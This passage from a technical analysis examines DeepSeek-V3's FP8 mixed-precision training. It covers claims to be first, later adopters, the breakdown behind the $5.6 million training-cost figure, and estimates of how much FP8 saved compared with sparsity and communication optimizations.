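- SwiGLU clamping limits the values inside the experts. Their activation function, SwiGLU, multiplies a linear part by a gate. DeepSeek kept the linear part between −10 and 10 and capped the gate at 10.

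Fishman and colleagues had also traced their FP8 failure to very large values from SwiGLU, so FP8 could have contributed to V4's spikes if V4 was trained in it. Indirect evidence makes FP8 pre-training very likely, but it is unconfirmed. DeepSeek built V4's training framework on V3's, and it says that a later stage, which prepared the experts for 4-bit weights, could reuse its existing FP8 training framework without changes. On V4's download page, DeepSeek also lists the precision of V4-Flash-Base, the model before post-training, as "FP8 Mixed", but a developer can convert BF16 weights to FP8 after training. The model card from DeepSeek (2026) covers the architecture and the data but does not give the training precision.

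Even if V4 was trained in FP8, the number format may not have caused the spikes. The larger version of V4 has more than twice as many parameters as V3, and DeepSeek also changed the optimizer, the attention mechanism and the residual connections. DeepSeek explains the spikes in terms of outliers and routing, not precision. FP8 could have made the outliers more harmful, but only a comparison with BF16 could show whether it did. V4 does show that V3's smooth training run did not guarantee the same for larger models built on the same framework.

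### In what sense V3 was first

DeepSeek has worded its claim to be first in two ways. In the 2024 report, it says it was the first to validate FP8 training on an "extremely large-scale model". *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* says that no open-source large model had used FP8 for training before V3. The later claim is narrower because it excludes private models.

Inflection-2 is evidence against the broader claim. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2*, published in November 2023, says the company trained the model on 5,000 H100 GPUs "in fp8 mixed precision", using about 10²⁵ operations. V3's training took 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, at 250 billion for each of its 14.8 trillion tokens. Inflection's run therefore used about 2.7 times as much compute as V3's, and it finished a year earlier. But other developers could learn little from the phrase "mixed precision", which doesn't specify how much of the arithmetic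 was in FP8 or how Inflection scaled the numbers.

Other predecessors also fell short of V3. Micikevicius and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter model, which was very large for 2022, but they simulated FP8 with 16-bit arithmetic. Peng and colleagues released working FP8 software in 2023, which the NAVER researchers later found unreliable. Fishman and colleagues used FP8 for trillion-token training, but their model was about a hundredth of V3's size. DeepSeek's report cites their work as an earlier success in large-scale pre-training.

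*Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) credits V3 more narrowly, with the first successful use of blockwise-scaled FP8 in a 671-billion-parameter mixture of experts on Hopper GPUs. That claim is safe, but so specific that hardly any other model could qualify. It is fairer to describe V3 as the first openly released model of its size with a detailed public account of its FP8 training. It was the largest FP8 model on record by total parameters, but not the largest FP8 run by compute.

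### Who has used FP8 since

Large developers have since adopted FP8, though not always in DeepSeek's form. Mishra and colleagues name NVIDIA's Nemotron-H models and Meta's Llama 4. Nemotron-H used one scaling factor per tensor, and NVIDIA and Meta both found they had to keep a few layers in higher precision. MiniMax-M2 and Ling-2.0 are closer to V3 because they use blockwise scaling. The translation company DeepL also reports training its language models in FP8, on a cluster of 544 H100 GPUs.

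The Apertus team said it stayed with BF16 because, although it had looked for architecture changes that would prevent outliers and so make FP8 usable, it had not tested any of them enough to risk them in the main run. In 2026 NVIDIA still described BF16 as standard practice and warned that lower precision can keep a model from converging, but it also called FP8 essential for training large mixture-of-experts models efficiently. Research has since moved on to 4-bit training, with FP8 as the baseline for accuracy. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* cites 12-billion-parameter models that NVIDIA trained in its 4-bit format, NVFP4, with accuracy close to that of FP8.

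## What FP8 contributed to the $5.6 million figure

The popular argument that FP8 made it possible for DeepSeek to train V3 for $5.6 million is wrong on two points. The training run was not most of the cost, and FP8 does not explain why the run needed so few GPU-hours. The reported GPU-hours themselves are credible.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* breaks the cost down by stage:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
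|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the context (the length of text the model can handle) | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $5.6 million figure is based on an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each H800, not on what DeepSeek paid. At $3 an hour, the same run would cost $8.4 million.

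### Whether the GPU-hours are right

In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek compared two network layouts and reported that V3 trained at 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 GPUs. At that speed, the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining take

14,800 / 272.8 = 54.25 days

54.25 days × 24 hours × 2,048 GPUs = 2.667 million GPU-hours

This is within 0.1% of the reported figure. The other published settings give the same daily speed of 272.8 billion tokens, since one training step took 19.926 seconds and processed 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens.

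Both figures come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows only that DeepSeek's account is consistent. The account also leaves almost no time for hardware failures. The pretraining total is exactly 14.8 times 180,000, DeepSeek's rounded number of hours per trillion tokens, so DeepSeek may have calculated the total from the run's normal speed instead of logging every hour.

NVIDIA engineers independently ran the V3 architecture on 1,024 H100 GPUs with the blockwise FP8 recipe and reached 1,412 tokens per second per GPU, compared with 1,542 in DeepSeek's run. At NVIDIA's speed, V3's pretraining would take 2.91 million GPU-hours, 9% more than DeepSeek reported. The H100 has the same FP8 and BF16 computing power as DeepSeek's H800s and faster links to neighbouring GPUs, so DeepSeek's software must have been very good. A well-tuned system could still achieve the GPU-hours DeepSeek reported.

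The research group Epoch AI checked the hours against the amount of arithmetic. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. That gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

which Epoch AI rounds to 3 × 10²⁴. The total from DeepSeek's own count, 3.7 × 10²⁴, is higher because it includes the comparisons between tokens in attention. Depending on the count, each GPU had to sustain about 340 to 390 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting and thought the hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design.

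The required speed is 35% to 39% of the H800's peak in BF16. In principle the chip could reach that speed without FP8, so the low number of hours doesn't by itself show that FP8 made the run cheap.

### What the figure leaves out

DeepSeek says that the $5.576 million covers only the official training of V3 and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a system to see what it contributes.) The excluded work includes the tests of FP8 itself. The larger of DeepSeek's two comparisons between FP8 and BF16 would add about $0.4 million at V3's cost per operation. The figure also excludes salaries and data collection.

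Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate much higher spending in *DeepSeek Debates*, an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis. They believe DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper GPUs, and they put the cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They say that treating the $6 million as the full cost is like treating one item on a bill of materials as the price of the whole product.

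These outside estimates don't contradict DeepSeek's figure, even if they are exactly right. The $5.576 million is the assumed cost of renting 2,048 GPUs for about two months. The $1.6 billion is the estimated cost of buying a fleet roughly 25 times as large, which DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it. The two companies use the fleet for trading, research and serving models to users as well as for training, and the hardware remains useful after any single run.

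Patel and colleagues also object that the $6 million omits the cost of owning the hardware. That objection is only partly fair, since a rental price normally covers a share of the purchase and operating costs. The figure also leaves out the research that made the run possible, which is a more serious omission. Patel and colleagues report, for example, that a team spent several months developing V3's attention mechanism.

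The $5.6 million figure also excludes R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 needed about $1 million of additional GPU time. The estimate is rough because DeepSeek had not published the number of questions in each training batch.

The narrow $5.6 million figure is the useful one for judging FP8, because the number format mainly affects the GPU time of a run. It is a poor guide to what a new company would have to spend to produce a model like V3.

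### What FP8 saves

FP8 can reduce arithmetic time, memory use on each GPU, and traffic between GPUs. The arithmetic saving is the most familiar, but conversions and promotion keep the speedup below the theoretical factor of two.

The memory saving comes mainly from activations. The GPU has to keep each linear layer's input until the backward pass, and FP8 halves the memory this takes. NVIDIA puts the saving at about 16 GB per GPU for V3, on chips that typically have 80 GB. DeepSeek also stored the inputs of SwiGLU in FP8 and recomputed its outputs when the backward pass needed them. It stored the output of attention in a 12-bit format, E5M6, which saves a quarter of the memory instead of half.

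Spare memory can also make training faster. When the activations don't fit in memory, the software has to discard some and recompute them later, or split each matrix across several GPUs, which adds communication between them. DeepSeek avoided splitting matrices, which it credits to a set of memory optimizations that included FP8.

DeepSeek kept Adam's two running averages in BF16 instead of FP32, which saves four bytes of memory per parameter, or 2.7 terabytes for the whole model. The technical report describes this in its FP8 section, but NVIDIA points out that the technique works equally well in BF16 training, so the saving doesn't come from FP8.

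The traffic saving matters because V3's experts are spread over many GPUs. In each mixture-of-experts layer, the GPUs send tokens to the chosen experts and then collect the results. DeepSeek sent the tokens in FP8, at one byte per number, but returned the results in BF16, at two bytes, because this step needs more accuracy. A round trip takes three bytes per number, instead of four with BF16 both ways.

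Epoch AI calculated that sending every token to eight experts in 16 bits, over the network between servers, would take more than 11 days in the forward pass alone. FP8 would halve that time. DeepSeek reduced the traffic further by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers, a saving that doesn't depend on the number format.

Wang and colleagues measured how much FP8 speeds up the transfers, using DeepSeek's communication library and data of V3's size. With the experts spread over 32 GPUs, the transfer itself was 1.7 times as fast as in BF16, or 1.63 times including conversion to and from FP8. With eight GPUs, the speedups were only 1.41 and 1.18 times. The speedup is less than twofold because the GPUs also have to send the scaling factors, which requires more buffers and synchronization.

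Faster transfers don't necessarily shorten the run, because DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, carries them out while the GPUs are computing. A transfer that finishes before the computation does adds almost no time. A BF16 run would have had more traffic, but its computation would also have been slower, leaving more time for the transfers to finish.

### An estimate of the cost in BF16

DeepSeek didn't publish a BF16 speed for V3, so the saving has to be estimated. Let g be the share of the FP8 run's time that went into FP8 matrix products, and let s be the speedup of those products over BF16. In BF16 the products take s times as long and everything else takes the same time, so

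BF16 time / FP8 time = 1 − g + g·s

If g is 0.5 and s is 2, the ratio is 1.5, and pretraining would have cost $8.0 million instead of $5.3 million. The table shows how the result depends on these two assumptions.

| Share of time in FP8 products (g) | Speedup of the products (s) | Time ratio | Pretraining cost in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.15 | $6.1 million |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | $6.7 million |
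| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | $8.0 million |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | $10.7 million |

The last row shows the most that faster arithmetic could have saved, because it assumes the GPUs did nothing but FP8 products. A BF16 run could exceed that figure only if it also lost time for other reasons, such as recomputing activations that no longer fit in memory.

A g of 0.5 is probably too high. NVIDIA found that matrix products take less than half of the execution time in V3, compared with about 70% in Meta's Llama 3 405B, a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. V3's small experts produce many small matrix products, and the GPUs spend much of their time routing and rearranging tokens. Some of V3's matrix products are also part of attention, which DeepSeek kept in higher precision. And if the 50% is a share of a BF16 run's time, doubling the speed of the matrix products would shorten that run by a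 quarter, which implies a BF16 cost of $7.1 million.

### Measured gains

Developers who have timed whole training steps in both formats mostly report smaller gains than the formula gives for g = 0.5 and s = 2. The last column of the table applies each measured ratio to V3's $5.328 million.

| Source | Model | Speed of FP8 relative to BF16 | Implied BF16 cost of V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
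| *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* | Dense, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters | 7% to 28% faster | $5.7–6.8 million |
| Wang and colleagues, standard blockwise recipe | V3 architecture, Hopper | 4% slower to 3% faster | $5.1–5.5 million |
| *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* | V3 architecture, Hopper | 3% faster | $5.5 million |
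| The same paper | Mixture of experts, 236 billion parameters, Hopper | 5% to 6% slower | $5.0–5.1 million |
| NVIDIA | V3 architecture, GB200 (Blackwell) | 22% faster | $6.5 million |

The largest gains came in tests on dense models, where FP8 cut the time of a forward and backward pass by 7% to 22%, matching the speed gains in the table. All or most of the saving came from the backward pass. The forward pass was slower in FP8 in three of the four settings, and in one of them, with the 7-billion-parameter model, it took 2,300 milliseconds instead of 1,760. The paper reports that throughput rose by only 4% to 19%, less than the pass times imply. Dense models spend more of their time on matrix products, so these results probably overstate how much FP8 could speed up V3.

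The tests on Hopper chips by Wang and colleagues are closer to V3 in architecture and hardware, but probably understate DeepSeek's gain. The team turned off the overlap between communication and computation, so transfers took up more of each step and faster arithmetic made less difference. The standard recipe also sent tokens to the experts in higher precision, whereas DeepSeek sent them in FP8.

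In the same tests, the team's recipe, which needs two conversions instead of up to twelve, was up to 16% faster than BF16. The team's headline figure of 21% is relative to the standard FP8 recipe, which was slower than BF16 in that setting.

The memory saving also depends on the software. In one setting, the standard recipe needed 73 GB per GPU, more than the 64 GB needed with BF16, while the team's recipe needed 56 GB. In *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*, storing activations in 4 bits did not speed up training while the GPUs still recomputed the same activations as before. Once the developers used the freed memory to avoid most of that recomputation, speed rose from 1,156 to 1,302 tokens per second per GPU.

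NVIDIA measured its 22% gain on a heavily tuned system and found almost the same gain on Qwen3-235B, another mixture-of-experts model. However, Blackwell chips apply the scaling factors inside their Tensor Cores, which the H800 cannot do. A comparison of FP8 and BF16 on the H100 would be most informative about DeepSeek's run, but NVIDIA published no BF16 result for V3 on that chip.

DeepSeek wrote its own matrix-product and communication code for this one model, so it may have gained more from FP8 than the Hopper tests suggest. A reasonable estimate of the cost of pretraining V3 in BF16 is $5.5 million to $8 million, with the lower half of that range more likely based on the measurements. FP8 probably saved DeepSeek between a few hundred thousand dollars and $2.7 million.

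### Sparsity and communication

Sparsity, the use of only a few experts for each token, saved far more. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that training Llama 3.1 405B took 2,448 billion operations per token, nearly ten times V3's 250 billion. At V3's cost per operation, training a dense model of Llama's size on the same 14.8 trillion tokens would cost about $52 million. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because GPUs process a dense model's large matrices more efficiently. V3 still outperformed Llama 3.1 405B in DeepSeek's evaluations, so the saving did not come from training a weaker model.

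How much computation V3's sparsity saves depends on which dense model it is compared with. Qwen2.5-72B needs 394 billion operations per token, only 1.6 times as many as V3. DeepSeek reports that V3 outperformed this model too, but relative to a dense model of this size, sparsity saves about as much as FP8 would under optimistic assumptions.

Sparsity also makes FP8 less valuable. It removes arithmetic, so routing, memory access and communication take up a larger share of the time, and FP8 speeds these up less. If FP8 products took 70% of the time, as in a dense model like Llama, doubling their speed would give a time ratio of 1.7 instead of 1.5.

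Efficient communication may also have mattered more than FP8. According to NVIDIA, exchanging tokens between experts can take up to 60% of the training time for a model like V3 without optimization, and NVIDIA's software reduces this to less than 10%. If the other work stays the same, that makes training up to 2.25 times as fast. Part of this gain can come from sending tokens in FP8, but most of the techniques work in any format.

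FP8 is an especially weak explanation for why V3 cost less than models from American companies. Patel and colleagues write that leading US labs had already been training in FP8 for some time. They give no details, but Inflection AI had announced an FP8 run a year before V3.

### Estimating compute from GPU-hours

The number format also matters to anyone who wants to work out how much computation a training run used. Analysts often start from the GPU-hours and assume a value for model FLOP utilization (MFU), the useful arithmetic done per second as a share of the chip's peak:

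operations = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × MFU

DeepSeek reports that each GPU achieved 432 trillion operations per second, an MFU of 43.7%. It calculated the MFU from the BF16 peak of about 988 trillion, even though most of the arithmetic was in FP8. The FP8 peak is twice as high and would give an MFU of 22%. Neither peak is an exact reference, because the run mixed the two formats.

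The method of counting operations matters less. The figure of 432 trillion operations per second includes all comparisons between tokens in attention, although a language model uses only those with earlier tokens. Excluding the unused half lowers the speed to 385 trillion operations per second and the MFU, measured against the BF16 peak, to 38.9%.

Epoch AI estimated an MFU of about 23% before DeepSeek published its own figure. The estimate is close to 22% partly by coincidence. Epoch AI assumed that DeepSeek used the PCIe version of the H800, with an FP8 peak of 1,500 trillion operations per second, but DeepSeek used the faster SXM version. Epoch AI also counted fewer operations per token. With the SXM peak, its count would have given about 17%.

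An analyst who knows that V3's pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours might assume an MFU of 40%, a reasonable value for a BF16 run. With the BF16 peak, this gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the 3.7 × 10²⁴ that follow from DeepSeek's count. Using the FP8 peak instead, because DeepSeek trained in FP8, doubles the estimate to 7.6 × 10²⁴. The opposite mistake, combining an MFU of 22% with the BF16 peak, gives 2.1 × 10²⁴, little more than half the true amount.
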